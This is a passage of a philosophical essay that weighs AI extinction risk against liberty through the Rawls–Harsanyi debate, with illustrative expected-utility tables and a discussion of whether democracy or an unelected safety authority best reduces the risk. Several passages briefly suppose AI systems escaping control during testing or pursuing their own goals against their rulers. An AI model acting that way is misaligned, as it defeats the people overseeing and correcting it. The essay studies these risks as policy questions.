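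A 19% chance of killing everyone is far more than many people would accept. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) suggests that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But Binder warns that people who care only about their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk, because they will die anyway, whereas humanity could continue without them.

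The parties have more reason to be patient than the people in Bostrom's models because they might represent a later generation, which would want earlier generations to have waited.

Bostrom's more detailed models suggest that the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Researchers may learn most about safety once they have an advanced system to test, so he favours moving quickly until such a system exists and then perhaps pausing for a few months or years before releasing it widely. If he is right, limiting training runs long before that point might lead to many deaths and make the eventual launch only slightly safer. A limit on release could improve safety more in less time, provided the system could not escape or do serious damage during testing.

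How much people lose by waiting also depends on what they can achieve without superintelligence. Option 2 restricts some research but could still allow AI designed to find new drugs. In Bostrom's example, a medical advance reduces age-related decline by 90% within five years. People might then prefer to wait fifty years for a safer launch, because their risk of dying over that time would be lower than their current risk over ten years. If ordinary medicine or limited AI could provide most of the benefits, the parties would come closer to meeting Rawls's condition that they care little about further gains.

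### What Bostrom leaves out, and his critics

Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any policy. They leave out people who might live in the future and stranger considerations, such as whether humans live in a computer simulation. In an online discussion of the paper, he added that he would not endorse considering only existing people, though he thinks doing so could be one part of a sensible moral view.

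A critic in that discussion pointed out that the same arithmetic would support killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable, because the simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under its assumptions. He also thought killing people in a lottery might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

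Rawls's parties would reject the lottery because they might represent someone who dies for other people's benefit. Maximin gives them the same reason to reject the gamble on superintelligence, even though the gamble leaves either everyone or nobody in the worst position, while the lottery is certain to leave some people there.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that it is reckless to publish such calculations while leaving the consideration of future people to later work. He fears that policymakers will treat the results as advice, and that Bostrom can then defend himself by saying he was only exploring one point of view. Häggström also objects that the models measure people's well-being and largely ignore their preferences. Many people want humanity to continue after they die, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living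 to the age of 1,000.

Bostrom considers people's concern for their families, but he thinks its effects roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. This does not answer Häggström, because someone who wants humanity to survive cares about more than the people they know. The parties could take account of that wish, since many of the citizens they represent will have it.

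Häggström's other complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk. Neither Option 1 nor Option 2 would guarantee this, because one country's voters can't consent for everybody else. Option 3 would make it harder still, since citizens could not even vote on the risks their own rulers took.

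### Whether any option guarantees a satisfactory minimum

In Gardiner's example, anyone who takes the second gamble is safe from the bullet. Bostrom argues that in real life "the baseline is not safe". Without a revolution in medicine, nearly everyone alive today will die within a century, and a war or pandemic could kill many of them much sooner. If he is right, the parties cannot secure a minimum just by preventing dangerous AI.

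A woman who dies of cancer at thirty during a nine-year pause, when a superintelligent system might have cured her, loses as much of her life as someone killed at thirty by a misaligned AI. If the parties compared only the worst thing that could happen to an individual, they would find an early death under every option. Maximin would then give them no reason to prefer a pause.

But Rawls's guaranteed minimum is the least advantaged position in a just society. That position includes all the basic liberties, but not protection from every misfortune. A just society can exist even if some of its members die young from diseases that nobody can yet cure, but it cannot exist after extinction. If the parties compare kinds of society, as Rawls did, ordinary mortality does not prevent them from finding a satisfactory minimum, although it still gives them a reason to want medical progress.

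Option 1 does not guarantee this minimum if ordinary regulation might fail to prevent extinction. Option 3 does not guarantee it either, because its citizens lose the vote, even if the authority keeps them alive and governs kindly. Option 2 could guarantee it against the danger from AI, but only if temporary limits would stop every dangerous system.

If temporary limits would not be enough, none of the three options offers what Rawls considered a satisfactory minimum. His parties could reasonably ignore further gains because they already had everything they needed as free and equal citizens. People under an unelected authority would lack something they needed, so they would have good reason to care about gaining more.

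### When the precaution could also be disastrous

Extinction is an outcome one can hardly accept, but Rawls's argument also requires that the option maximin selects have no such outcome. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, raise this objection against philosophers who apply Rawls's reasoning to climate policy. Rawls imagined a choice between two clearly defined options, one whose worst position is acceptable and one whose worst position is intolerable. In climate policy, they argue, nobody knows in enough detail how to build an energy system without carbon emissions, and the proposed measures may carry catastrophic risks of their own.

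They also point out that no single agent makes the real choice. A country that restricts its industries may only drive them abroad, and a government that acts too boldly may lose the next election to one that does nothing. The original position avoids this difficulty because the parties choose principles for a whole society and expect its citizens to follow them. But the difficulty returns when a legislature tries to carry out Option 2, since developers could move to a country with weaker rules.

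Bostrom lists several ways a pause on AI could do harm. Development might continue in secret or under military control, where fewer people could oversee it. Computing hardware might keep improving during the pause, so AI would advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. Governments might build a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause and become more totalitarian as a result. Most of these problems could arise under Option 2, but courts and voters would have some chance to correct them.

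A pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. Each new group of people in charge may find its own reasons for delay if they are always healthy enough to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this in most cases, but he worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with broad discretion over timing. The authority in Option 3 would have that discretion, and people dying for lack of a cure could not vote to end the delay.

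## Making the same choice by expected utility, as Harsanyi proposed

Under maximin, the safety authority in Option 3 gets no credit for making extinction less likely unless it makes extinction impossible. Harsanyi thought the parties should instead choose by expected utility, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results, so every reduction in risk counts. If he was right, the parties could compare the three options even though all of them carry some risk of extinction, but they would have to put a value on liberty and estimate the probability of disaster.

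### Harsanyi's version of the original position

By 1953, Harsanyi was using the idea of a choice made without knowing one's own place in society, four years before Rawls published on it. The economist William Vickrey had used it in 1945, in a paper that Arrow says all later writers overlooked.

Harsanyi imagined a man who prefers capitalism to socialism because he is a wealthy capitalist under one system and would be a minor official under the other. This is only a personal preference. The man makes a moral judgement if he compares the two systems as though he had the same chance of being the best-off person, the second-best-off person, and so on down to the worst-off. Harsanyi called this the equiprobability assumption. In a society of n people, the chance of being any one of them is 1/n. If uᵢ is the utility of person i, the expected utility of living in that society is

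(1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ),

which is the average utility of its members. Suppose that nine people out of ten have a utility of 10 under one system and the tenth has 2, while everyone has 8 under another. Harsanyi's chooser takes the first system, because its average is 9.2. Someone following maximin takes the second.

The chooser has to imagine having other people's tastes as well as their circumstances. To judge whether a fish-heavy diet is fair to the students in a dormitory, one has to ask whether they like fish. Harsanyi measured how much people want something by the risks they would run for it. He inferred, for example, that someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000 values $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as $5. The same method can measure how much people value a liberty.

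### Harsanyi's counterexamples to maximin

In Harsanyi's example, someone in New York has two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but to take it they must fly there at once, and the plane might crash. Maximin selects the New York job, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job, because a dull life is a better worst outcome than death. Harsanyi added that people who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

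Rawls did not recommend maximin for choices like this one, where the chance of disaster is known to be tiny and the possible gain is large. But Harsanyi thought this restriction made the rule pointless. He argued that maximin leads to sensible choices only when expected utility leads to much the same choices.

The choice about AI resembles the job offers in that people can accept a worse life in return for a smaller chance of death, but the size of the risk is different. If the New York job is worth nine-tenths as much as the Chicago job, and death is worth nothing, then Chicago is the better choice only if the chance of a crash is below 10%. Nobody would think it irrational to refuse a flight with a one-in-five chance of crashing. Harsanyi's example shows that probabilities matter, but it gives no reason to accept a large risk from AI.

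Harsanyi's other counterexamples concern the difference principle. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi argued that the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, even though the drug would do the other patient far more good. Rawls replied in 1974 that his principle was meant for large institutions, not for a doctor's decisions. Harsanyi answered that a country deciding how to use its medical staff faces the same problem with hundreds of thousands of patients. His answer seems right, but these cases are about who should get a scarce good. We can learn little from them about extinction, which would leave nobody better off than anyone else.

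### The AI case in numbers

All the values and probabilities in this calculation are illustrative. Let survival with full liberty be worth 1, survival under a restriction r, and extinction 0. Let p be the probability of extinction without the restriction and q the probability with it. For the people alive at the time, the restriction has the higher expected utility when

(1 − q) × r > 1 − p.

The table uses r = 0.9.

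| Illustrative case | Without the restriction | With the restriction | Higher expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk falls from 20% to 5% | 0.80 | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 | Restriction |
| Extinction risk falls from 10% to 2% | 0.90 | 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882 | Liberty |
| Extinction risk falls from 20% to 5%, but the restriction adds a separate 10% chance of permanent despotism, valued at 0 | 0.80 | 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 | Liberty |

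In the last case, 5 futures out of 100 end in extinction, 10 end in despotism, and people survive under the restriction in the other 85. The restriction would still have the higher expected utility if the chance of despotism were below about 6%, or if life under despotism had a utility above 0.35.

In Harsanyi's measure of utility, r = 0.9 means that people would accept up to a 10% risk of death to avoid the restriction. Few would accept such a risk to avoid the temporary limits in Option 2, which most citizens would hardly notice. If r were 0.999, those limits would be worth having even if they reduced the risk of extinction only from 10% to 9.9%. But r has to reflect everything people would lose under a restriction, including any cures it delays, so it might be much lower for someone who is seriously ill. Some people might well risk death to avoid living permanently under rulers they could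 not remove.

By the same formula, a restriction on liberty is worth imposing if the loss it causes, 1 − r, is less than (p − q)/(1 − q). That limit is about 16% of the value of free survival in the first case and 8% in the second. This method can give liberty great weight, but not strict priority. Enough extra wealth could also compensate for losing it, a trade that Rawls's rule forbids.

Harsanyi accepted this. He thought some poor countries might be unable to start economic growth without concentrating power in the government and perhaps curtailing some civil liberties, and he asked what right a moral philosopher had to forbid it. He added that this did not justify the complete suppression of liberty by the dictatorships of his day. His method could likewise reject Option 3, but only because of what the authority would probably do to people's lives.

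A small fall in the average can also mean a large loss for a few people. Suppose a country of 100 million people imprisons 10,000 AI researchers, and the value of each researcher's life falls from 1 to 0.2. The average falls by only 0.00008, so imprisoning them has the higher expected utility if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.008 percentage points. A utilitarian could reply that such a policy would frighten everyone else, which would lower the average further. But the researchers' freedom would still depend on the calculation.

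### Future people, and a population that depends on the choice

These figures leave out later generations. Let F be the value of all their lives, on a scale where free survival for the present generation is worth 1. If a restriction is temporary and affects only people alive now, it wins when

(1 − q) × (r + F) > (1 − p) × (1 + F).

In the second case in the table, where liberty won, the restriction now wins if F is above 0.225. Barrett and Schmidt report a conservative estimate of 10,000 future people for every person alive today, which could make F about 10,000. A restriction with r = 0.9 would then be justified if it lowered a 10% risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. Because the value of future people is so large, even a restriction that made the lives of everyone alive today worthless would be justified if it lowered the risk by about 0.01 percentage points.

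If every later generation also lives under the restriction, the results are the same as in the table, because both sides of the comparison are multiplied by 1 + F. A large future therefore strongly supports severe temporary limits, but it adds nothing to the case for an authority that makes every generation's life worse in the same proportion.

Harsanyi's principle, however, maximises average utility rather than total utility. When the population is fixed, both rank outcomes the same way, as Arrow notes, because dividing every total by the same number doesn't change their order. But extinction changes the size of the population. Suppose again that there are six possible generations of equal size and that disaster threatens the fourth. Suppose also that a free life is worth 1, the life of someone AI kills is worth 0.5, and a life under permanent restriction is worth 0.7.

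| Illustrative outcome | Value of a life in each generation | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction in the fourth generation | 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.875 | 3.5 |
| Survival under restriction | 1, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.85 | 5.1 |

Average utility is higher with extinction. Restricted lives are well worth living, and the fourth generation would be better off with the restriction than without it, but survival lowers the average by adding two generations whose lives fall below it. Total utility is higher with survival, but using the total again lets enormous numbers outweigh liberty.

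The equiprobability assumption cannot settle whether to use the average or the total. It gives the chooser an equal chance of being any member of society, but here the choice determines who the members are. If the chooser is certain to be someone who lives, the expected utility is the average. If the chooser might also be one of the people who never live, with a value of 0, the total is divided by six generations whichever option is chosen, so the ranking matches that of the total. Rawls excluded people who never live from the original position. Confining the calculation to one generation avoids the problem but ignores everyone who comes later.

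Harsanyi thought Rawls's theory also had trouble with future generations. Technological progress will probably make later generations richer, so saving for them takes from the poorer to give to the richer, and the difference principle would require no saving. Arrow pointed out that maximin might even require early generations to run down their capital. Rawls's 1971 remedy was to assume that the parties care about their descendants. Harsanyi called this completely ad hoc, since the parties are selfish in every other way. His objection is weaker against Rawls's later savings rule.

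It also assumes that later generations will be better off. If one of them is going to die in an AI catastrophe, it may be the worst-off generation, and the difference principle could then require earlier generations to spend a great deal to protect it.

Utilitarianism seems to demand too much saving. Frank Ramsey showed in 1928 that it could easily require a society to save more than half its income. Harsanyi replied that Ramsey's calculation exaggerated how much later people would gain. New technology can make an investment useless, as railways did to canals. People also enjoy wealth less when everyone around them is equally wealthy, and inheriting a fortune can take away their interest in work. These are good reasons to think that extra income will matter less to our descendants, but not that being alive will, so they do little to limit what a utilitarian might demand in order to prevent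 extinction. The point about canals still applies to efforts to prevent extinction, because limits on computing power would achieve little if researchers learned to build dangerous AI with much less of it.

### Whether the parties have any probabilities to use

Rawls agreed that someone in complete ignorance who had to use probabilities might reasonably treat every possibility as equally likely. But he objected to using probabilities without evidence for them. The parties don't know how many people are rich or poor, or how many belong to each religion, so he thought they had no basis for the calculation.

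Harsanyi answered, much as Friedman did, that people's choices imply probabilities even if they never think about them. Someone who prefers a free bet on a candidate winning to the same bet on the candidate losing is treating the candidate's chance of winning as at least one-half. He argued that people who follow maximin likewise act as if the worst outcome were almost certain, which they have no reason to believe.

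But people do not always choose as if they had definite probabilities. Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, discusses a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 51 red balls and 49 white ones, and another holds 100 red and white balls in unknown proportions. Many people would draw from the first urn whether red or white wins a prize. Choosing it when red wins suggests that they expect the second urn to have fewer than 51 red balls, but choosing it when white wins suggests that they expect more than 51. Harsanyi would have to call this irrational, but it could also be a sensible preference for known odds. Peres adds that social norms often require people to be especially prudent when they decide for others, as Rawls's parties do.

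Assuming an equal chance of being each person doesn't tell the parties how likely extinction is. Treating all outcomes as equally likely doesn't settle this either, because the probability then depends on how the outcomes are divided. Extinction has a probability of one-half if the outcomes are survival and extinction, but one-third if survival is split into free and despotic societies. The parties would need evidence about AI, and the result would depend heavily on whose estimate they used. Suppose the authority in Option 3 could remove the whole danger without any risk of despotism. At the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the authority would be worth having only if people would refuse to run a 5% risk of death to avoid living under it. At an estimate of 50%, most people would probably prefer the authority.

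Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, doubts that the parties can use even a modest version of equiprobability. To calculate their prospects under a principle, they would have to know how many people would be in each social class if their society adopted it, and he thinks nobody could know this for some of the principles they must compare. The objection matters less for extinction, which kills people of every class, than for restrictions that fall on a few people, such as the imprisoned researchers, because the average depends on how many there are.

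### How cautious the parties should be

Arrow thought Rawls's argument relied partly on an extreme aversion to risk, a criticism related to the charge of infinite caution that Sunstein answered. He also thought Rawls was wrong to say that average utilitarianism assumes people are neutral about risk. If utilities come from the gambles people would accept, those utilities already reflect how cautious people are.

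Arrow showed that maximin is a limiting case of average utility when each utility U is replaced with −1/Uᵃ, where a higher a represents a more cautious person. For example, a society of two people with utilities of 1 and 9 has a higher average than one with utilities of 3 and 4. But when a is 1, the first society's total becomes about −1.11 and the second's about −0.58, so the second ranks higher. As a increases without limit, the ranking depends only on the worst-off person.

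The same formula explains why maximin left the three options tied. Suppose extinction has a very small positive value, since the formula cannot take 0. A chooser with a very high but finite a would then select the option that made extinction least likely. The difference between a risk of one in ten and one in a million stops affecting the choice only when a becomes infinite, as in maximin.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's, which Weithman explains and then criticises. She calculates an option's value by starting with its worst outcome and adding the possible gains above it, but a cautious person counts the chance of each gain as smaller than it is. In one of her examples, the person squares that chance. Her method gives different results from ordinary expected utility in the illustrative cases.

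| Illustrative case | Without the restriction | With the restriction | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 5% | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.95² × 0.9 = 0.812 | Restriction |
| 10% to 2% | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.98² × 0.9 = 0.864 | Restriction |
| 20% to 5%, with a 10% chance of despotism | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.85² × 0.9 = 0.650 | Restriction, narrowly |

Someone this cautious would accept the restriction in all three cases, even with a 10% chance of permanent despotism. Buchak thinks people who choose for others should be as cautious as is reasonable, which would apply to the parties. A cautious person chooses whatever makes the worst outcomes less likely, which does not automatically protect liberty. In the third case, the total chance of disaster is 20% without the restriction and 15% with it.

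A defender of Rawls could instead reject Harsanyi's assumption of continuity, which says that people will risk any bad outcome for a better prospect if the risk is low enough. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, argues that this is where the two men really disagree. People seem to accept even a small risk of death when they cross a road for a trivial reason. Rawls could say that losing the basic liberties is different, so that no gain in wealth is worth any risk of it. Daskal doubts that such sharp breaks in value make sense, though he thinks a break of this kind might support part of Rawls's first principle.

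When extinction is a possible outcome, the parties' choice depends on where the break comes. If it separates a society with all the basic liberties from every other outcome, the parties should maximise the chance of having such a society. They would choose Option 1 over Option 3 even if extinction were 99% likely under Option 1, because Option 3 gives them no chance of full liberty. They would prefer Option 2 to both if its limits restricted no basic liberty and made extinction less likely. But if the break separates being alive from being dead, they should choose whichever option makes survival most likely, which could be Option 3.

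### A disagreement about morality

Rawls also objected that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons. It applies a rule that suits one person's choices to a whole society. Someone may reasonably accept a painful operation now for years of health later, because the same person suffers and benefits. But the imprisoned researchers would suffer so that other people could have a slightly better chance of surviving. The researchers would gain the same small improvement in safety as everyone else, but that would hardly make up for being in prison.

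Harsanyi could answer that the method treats everyone equally, because each person's interests count the same and the chooser might be one of the researchers. He offered this equal treatment as a second justification for the equiprobability assumption, besides the idea that all possibilities are equally likely when one knows nothing. Arrow was unpersuaded by the related complaint that utilitarianism uses some people for the benefit of others, and asked whether this was any different from Rawls's own theory, which uses the talents of the able for the benefit of the less able. But prison, unlike a tax on a talented person's income, takes away basic liberties.

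The political philosopher Michael Moehler thinks that decision theory cannot resolve the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi. Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on the Rawls-Harsanyi Dispute* (2018) reports that many commentators agree with Harsanyi and see the dispute as mainly about which rule of rational choice fits the original position. Moehler argues that Rawls and Harsanyi started from different moral ideals and built different choice situations to represent them, so neither wins. If he is right, calculating the risks from AI more accurately would not show whether the parties should be willing to trade liberty for other benefits. One would first have to decide whether justice requires a society to add up everyone's interests with equal weight, or to offer each person terms they could accept as a free and equal citizen.

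Rejecting maximin also doesn't commit anyone to Harsanyi's rule of maximizing average utility. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds the argument for maximin uncompelling but points out that adding up utilities is only one of many ways to combine people's interests.

### What people chose in experiments

In *Choosing Justice* (1992), the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer report 98 experiments that tested what people would choose when they did not know their own place. The experiments used groups of five students at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw.

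The students considered four principles for distributing income. They could maximise the lowest income, as Rawls proposed, or the average income, as a stand-in for Harsanyi's principle. They could also maximise the average after guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or after limiting the gap between the richest and the poorest. In the basic version, each student read about the principles, passed a test on them and practised by choosing principles in four situations. After each choice, the student drew a slip assigning them an income class and received $1 for every $10,000 of yearly income in that class.

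The group then discussed, usually for about 25 minutes, which principle to apply to a larger payment, and voted by secret ballot. If they all agreed, the experimenters picked an income distribution that fitted the principle and gave each student a random place in it. Otherwise, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, only one chose to maximise the lowest income, and ten chose to maximise the average. About three in four chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. In discussion, many students wanted nobody to go hungry, but also wanted people to have a reason to work and a chance to become rich. Only seven of the groups that had to agree unanimously failed to do so, all of them in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly told groups to stop and vote after five minutes.

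The result also held up when Frohlich and Oppenheimer changed the experiment. In some versions they made the low incomes lower and the high incomes higher. In others they credited each student with $40 and had the groups decide how to distribute losses from it. In still others they removed every mention of justice from the instructions. The earlier *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) found slightly more support for Rawls's principle among students who were more willing to take risks, the opposite of what you would expect if maximin appealed mainly to the cautious.

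In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents. The agents favoured the same principle more uniformly than the students had, but their judgements varied with the underlying model and the language of their persona descriptions. Like AI models' estimates of extinction risk, these choices add little independent evidence.

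These experiments count against the claim that people behind a veil of ignorance would naturally choose the difference principle. They provide much less evidence about the priority of liberty. The 1987 paper notes that it tested only the distribution of income, over which individual rights take precedence in Rawls's theory. The students also risked only a few dollars, whereas Rawls's parties choose for whole lives. Teng, Wang and Yang describe a reading of Rawls on which people protect the least advantaged because losing primary goods would be so bad for them, and no student in Manitoba stood to lose anything comparable.

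If people reasoned about extinction as they did about income, they might set a maximum acceptable risk and then choose whatever gave them the best lives within it. With a limit of 5%, they would accept the restriction that cuts the risk from 20% to 5%, even if they valued liberty so highly that the restriction lowered their expected utility. With a limit of 10%, they would not need the restriction that cuts the risk from 10% to 2%. They might find it harder to agree on the limit than on the principle. When groups chose a minimum income, the average was about $10,300 in Manitoba and $19,700 in Poland.

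## Whether the parties would give up equal political liberty for safety

Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked the students in their experiments to divide money, but not to give up a right. Porter and Gibbons ask whether the parties must insist on equal political liberty, which Option 3 abolishes.

### Porter and Gibbons's argument

By "democracy" they mean any political system in which all citizens have an equal vote. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

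1. An existential catastrophe would destroy people's lives and moral powers, so the parties would care greatly about preventing one.
2. Most voters know little about politics, and less about technical subjects such as AI.
3. Most voters also form their political beliefs irrationally.
4. Elected politicians favour policies with visible benefits before the next election, and leave the costs to people who cannot yet vote.
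5. It is therefore doubtful that democracy always minimises existential risk, and some liberal system without equal votes might do better.
6. So the parties have a reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice, and to let societies experiment with such systems.

Voters can have good reason to stay ignorant. Suppose it takes forty hours to understand a proposed law on AI, and the better policy would be worth $100,000 to a citizen. If their vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, the expected return on those forty hours is about one cent. Biased beliefs do an individual voter equally little harm, and a voter who gives them up may lose friends.

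No one can compare governments by watching them handle several existential catastrophes, so Porter and Gibbons rely on indirect evidence about whether a system's decisions are generally informed, rational and far-sighted. They compare the parties to Forrest, a man who must bet on several horse races without time to study the horses. He sees a colt hobble past with three legs in casts. The other horses might be in worse condition, but he has reason to doubt that this one will win every race.

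Porter and Gibbons call their alternative "political experimentalism". One society might try an epistocracy, which gives better-informed people more political power. Another might choose its legislators by lot, so that they don't worry about re-election. Rawls thought a theory of justice could not determine in advance whether a market economy with private ownership or a socialist one would suit a particular country. Porter and Gibbons say much the same about political systems, though they admit that Rawls also valued democracy for reasons besides its results.

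Porter and Gibbons conclude only that the parties have a "significant" reason to drop the requirement of democracy, which other reasons might outweigh. One such reason is Rawls's view that equal political liberty supports citizens' self-respect. Porter and Gibbons suspect that such arguments fail but do not try to show it. The parties would still keep every other basic liberty, fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle, so any political inequality would have to benefit the people with less power. Porter and Gibbons explicitly exclude autocracy. Their argument could support Option 3 only if the authority respected free speech and the courts and opened its posts to everyone on fair terms, none of which the option as described guarantees.

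The argument only requires the parties to care a great deal about reducing the risk of extinction. They don't have to rank extinction below despotism or find a system that removes the risk entirely. The argument therefore doesn't need maximin, and someone who prefers Harsanyi's method could accept it too.

Short-termism is a weaker objection to leaving voters in charge of AI than to leaving them in charge of asteroid defence. Porter and Gibbons describe most existential risks as distant, individually unlikely and hard to understand. AI is hard to understand, but many people who fear it expect trouble within a decade or two, when today's younger politicians may still be in office.

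### Whether a doubt is enough

The parties are choosing a general rule, so they have to consider what would happen if any society could abolish equal votes in the name of safety, including a society whose rulers wanted to abolish them anyway. Hardly any rule gives the best result every time. Stopping at a red light on an empty road makes nobody safer, but if the law let drivers decide which red lights to ignore, some would judge badly and others would abuse the permission.

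Porter and Gibbons could reply that they claim to have found only one reason among others. They think it would be irrational, other things being equal, to rule out a system that might save a society. But other things are not equal if permission to experiment is itself dangerous. Whether it is dangerous depends on who may start an experiment, how large it is, how long it lasts and what counts as success, and they leave these questions open.

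The same reasoning could undermine other liberties. Freedom of speech probably does not always minimise existential risk, because someone might publish instructions for making a dangerous virus or AI system. Porter and Gibbons accept that the parties may have reason to drop other requirements if these also conflict with safety, so their promise to keep the remaining liberties is less secure than it first appears.

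The comparison of democracy to an injured colt also has a problem, because existing democracies are richer and less prone to famine than existing non-democracies. Porter and Gibbons do not deny this, but they answer that the credit may belong to liberal institutions such as individual rights, not to elections, and that most existing non-democracies are authoritarian. A liberal society without equal votes might do better than either. Such societies are rare, perhaps because hardly anyone has tried to create one, or perhaps because rulers whom citizens cannot remove seldom stay liberal. The parties would need to know which explanation is right before they relied on the other liberties to survive the loss of equal political liberty.

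### Whether an experiment could be judged and reversed

Suppose the yearly risk of existential catastrophe is 0.2% in a society with an elected government and 0.1% in one governed by experts. After twenty years, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 96% in the first society and 98% in the second. Both societies will probably still exist, so nobody will be able to tell from the outcome that the experts halved the risk. If a catastrophe happens, it may start in a third country and kill everyone in both.

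People would have to judge the experiment by other signs, such as government spending on safety research, and officials can manipulate these. Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, describe Chinese officials who turn off air-pollution monitors when pollution rises, or put them where the air is clean. A safety authority that citizens could not dismiss would be similarly tempted to report that all was well.

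The value of an experiment also depends on whether a society can end it. Suppose the present risk of extinction is 10%. A new system has a 30% chance of lowering it to 6% and a 70% chance of raising it to 13%. If people can recognise a failure and go back before it does any harm, the average risk is 8.8%, so the experiment is worthwhile. If they can't go back, the average is 10.9%, and they would have been safer without it.

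Restoring equal political liberty could be impossible if rulers had used AI to replace the soldiers and officials who might disobey them. In *Liberalism Forever*, which defends markets and democracy as the best way to govern a future with advanced AI, Goldstein and Salib discuss a related fear that AI could let an institution preserve its values indefinitely. They point out that this would require a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power, which has never existed. They think regular elections, separated powers and individual rights prevent one from emerging.

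This reassurance does not apply to Option 3, which removes the elections. The authority would need nearly unchallenged power to stop every dangerous AI system in the world, and it would become harder to remove as it became more effective.

Goldstein and Salib also discuss the worry that governments will neglect their citizens once AI does most of the work. They expect citizens to keep some influence as long as citizens own the AI systems and the government needs their taxes. They contrast this with a Gulf oil state, which owns the oil itself and needs only a few people to extract and sell it. An authority that controlled the only powerful AI would be more like the oil state.

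Citizens might not believe the authority if it promised to bring back elections after ten years. Goldstein and Salib describe a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that suggests why. In the model, a rich elite facing a revolution would like to promise the poor a larger share of the wealth, but the poor expect the elite to break the promise once the danger of revolt has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because the vote is hard to take back. Citizens who had handed over their votes would have lost this protection, and AI might also have made revolt hopeless.

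Goldstein and Salib are less sure that AI would make rulers safe from revolt. New weapons might be cheap enough for ordinary citizens to threaten the state, and AI systems with their own goals might come into conflict with the rulers they served. Neither possibility would reassure the parties much. An authority whose AI systems began to pursue their own goals would have failed at the task for which people had given up their votes.

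These difficulties apply much less to small experiments. A city might choose its council by lot for five years, or a parliament might give a chamber of experts power over AI licences and keep the right to abolish it. Porter and Gibbons could welcome both, since they don't specify how large experiments should be. But if elected legislators can end the experiment, equal votes still ultimately decide whether it continues, so the parties may be able to permit it without giving up the requirement of democracy.

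### Whether voters make a society safer

Some defenders of democracy believe that large groups can make good decisions even when their members know little. They often cite a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each of 101 voters has an independent 60% chance of choosing the better of two policies, the majority will choose it about 98% of the time. Porter and Gibbons doubt that most voters are better than chance on questions like existential risk. If each voter has only a 40% chance of choosing the better policy, the majority will choose it about 2% of the time. The better policy also may not be on the ballot.

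Defenders of democracy also say that diverse groups can outperform experts, and that voters can follow parties or newspapers that know more than they do. Porter and Gibbons answer that a diverse group still needs a minimum level of competence. They add that voters often follow sources they find entertaining or already agree with, and that parties pander to voters' mistaken beliefs.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that democracy should be central to any effort to prevent catastrophe. Both studied existential risk, at Oxford and Cambridge, and they complained that a small, unrepresentative group had too much influence over how people understood the subject. They give three reasons for involving the public.

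The future of humanity is everyone's concern, and people disagree about which risks are worth taking. Someone who hopes that technology will overcome the limits of human biology sees slowing it down as a danger, while someone else sees it as a precaution. Experts on machine learning may know more about how likely an AI system is to escape control, but that knowledge doesn't settle how much wealth or freedom other people should give up to prevent it. An epistocracy would give experts more power over both questions.

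Cremer and Kemp also expect diverse groups to make more accurate judgements. They rely on the kind of research that Porter and Gibbons consider too optimistic. But Cremer and Kemp's proposal does not depend on uninformed voting, since they want ordinary citizens to meet, study the evidence and discuss it before approving policies.

Their third reason is that voters, who would have to live with the results, can block extreme measures. They doubt that a diverse group of citizens would agree to sacrifice a billion people for a tiny improvement in humanity's long-term prospects. They cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and that the public is often more cautious than its government. Surveys find little support for using nuclear weapons, and citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping measures. Many critics even complain that the public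 is too frightened of nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

This evidence is a problem for Porter and Gibbons, who describe voters as paying too little attention to danger. It suggests that voters can take serious dangers seriously, but not that they will focus on the right ones. Fear of a technology does not always make people safer. Someone who worries about climate change, for example, might think that public opposition to nuclear power has made it worse.

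Goldstein and Salib defend elections in a way that depends less on what voters know. They concede that democracy's advantage in gathering information may shrink as technology helps individuals predict more accurately, but argue that elections would still let people correct mistakes. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they can't identify the best policy. Goldstein and Salib expect this to matter more with advanced AI, because people will be less certain which policies will work and bad rulers could stay in power for longer.

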